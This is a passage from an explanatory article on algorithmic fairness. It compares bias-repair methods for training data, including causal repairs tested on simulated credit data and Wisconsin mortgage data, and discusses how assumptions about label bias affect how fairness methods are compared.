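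They also ran their own comparison on data that had equal base rates before they added bias, training random forests after each ordinary repair. Adversarial training performed best when labels were wrong but did poorly when records were missing. Reweighing did worse than expected even when records were missing, the case it suits in theory. The added bias affected Feldman's repair less than it affected the other methods, possibly because the simulated features were independent of each other given S and the label, which suits a repair that treats features one at a time. Neither stage was better for both kinds of bias.

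### A repair based on a causal model

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that repair can avoid the tradeoff. They imagine a world in which S has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. Base rates are equal there, so an accurate classifier can also be fair. They repair the data by trying to turn real records into the records people would have had in that world.

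The two repairs tested, fairadapt and residual-based warping, preserve people's ranks within their group, as Feldman's method does. But they also follow a causal diagram, change only what S affects, and adjust the labels too. The engineer has to know the correct diagram, with no hidden common causes, and regard every effect of S on the outcome as unjust. If race affects debt and debt affects repayment, the repairs also remove the racial difference in repayment that arises through debt.

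The researchers first simulated 25 credit datasets and an ideal version of each. They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The first number in each pair in the table is the demographic parity difference in percentage points. The second is the chance that a random person with a favourable label scores higher than a random person with an unfavourable one.

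| Data used for training and testing | Simulated credit data | Mortgage data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 / 0.887 | 19.1 / 0.716 |
| Ideal world | 1.3 / 0.897 | Unknown |
| Repaired with fairadapt | 1.8 / 0.886 | 1.1 / 0.712 |
| Repaired with warping | 1.8 / 0.893 | 0.6 / 0.713 |

The disparity almost disappears with little apparent loss of performance. But each row measures performance against its own labels, so the repaired rows show that a model can predict the repaired labels, not that those labels are right. In the loan example, a repair that gave favourable labels to 10 unqualified people would also remove the conflict between parity and measured accuracy.

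Leininger and colleagues also trained models on the original data with an increasingly strict fairness penalty. Stricter models performed worse on the original test data but better on the ideal and repaired test data. This is evidence that the tradeoff depends on the labels used for scoring. It doesn't favour repair over constrained training, because the models that improved were constrained.

### The type of bias has to be assumed

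All these results rest on an assumption about how the records went wrong, and the records alone seldom settle it. In the opening example, the data show 40 favourable labels in one group and 30 in the other. At least three explanations fit:

- Ten labels are wrong, and the right classifier accepts 40 people in each group.
- The base rates really differ, and accepting 40 unprivileged people means 10 real errors.
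- The base rates are equal, but about 17 qualified unprivileged people are missing from the data. The right classifier then accepts only 30 of the 100 who remain.

Favier and colleagues show that data can at least rule out some explanations. In one of their invented datasets, 71% of men and 27% of women have a favourable label, including all men with doctorates and two thirds of women with doctorates. If random errors removed some women's favourable labels, at least two thirds of those labels must have remained, so at most 41% of women can be truly qualified. The men's labels show no sign of random error, so their true rate is 71%. Random label errors therefore can't reconcile these data with equal base rates. The data do fit the assumption that men and women with the same degree are equally qualified and that a third of qualified women lost their favourable labels. These checks require accurate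 estimates of each person's probability of a favourable label, which real data rarely allow.

A second, better label would help more. Defrance and colleagues used a dataset of 856 students with two labels: other people's guesses about whether each student would pass, and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses, which Lenders and Calders (2022) describe in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* as biased against men. The methods with the best tradeoff between fairness and accuracy when scored against the guesses did worse when scored against the actual results, where fairness and accuracy rose together. Because the dataset is so small, this is stronger evidence that the ranking of methods can change than it is evidence of which method is best.

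### Reading a gap of a few points

Biased labels matter most when two methods accept different numbers of people. Suppose one method accepts 10 more of 100 unprivileged applicants than another, and 6 of the 10 are qualified. Its true accuracy in that group is 2 points higher. But if a quarter of qualified applicants are wrongly labelled unfavourable, only 4.5 of the 10 have a favourable label on average, and the method's measured accuracy is 1 point lower.

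If both methods accept the same share of the group, random errors of this kind shrink the measured difference in accuracy but don't reverse it. If a quarter of favourable labels are wrong, a true difference of 4 points is measured as 3. Comparing methods at equal acceptance rates in each group therefore gives some protection against ranking them in the wrong order. This doesn't help if the errors follow a pattern that one method learns better than another, such as wrong labels for everyone from a particular neighbourhood.

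The standard datasets may be flawed in different ways. COMPAS records re-arrest, so heavier policing of one group could make its labels wrong. German Credit covers only people who received a loan, so records may be missing. Adult's labels may be accurate about income and still reflect unequal pay. Islam and colleagues didn't hold acceptance rates equal across methods, so biased labels could have widened, narrowed or reversed the differences of a few points they reported between stages.
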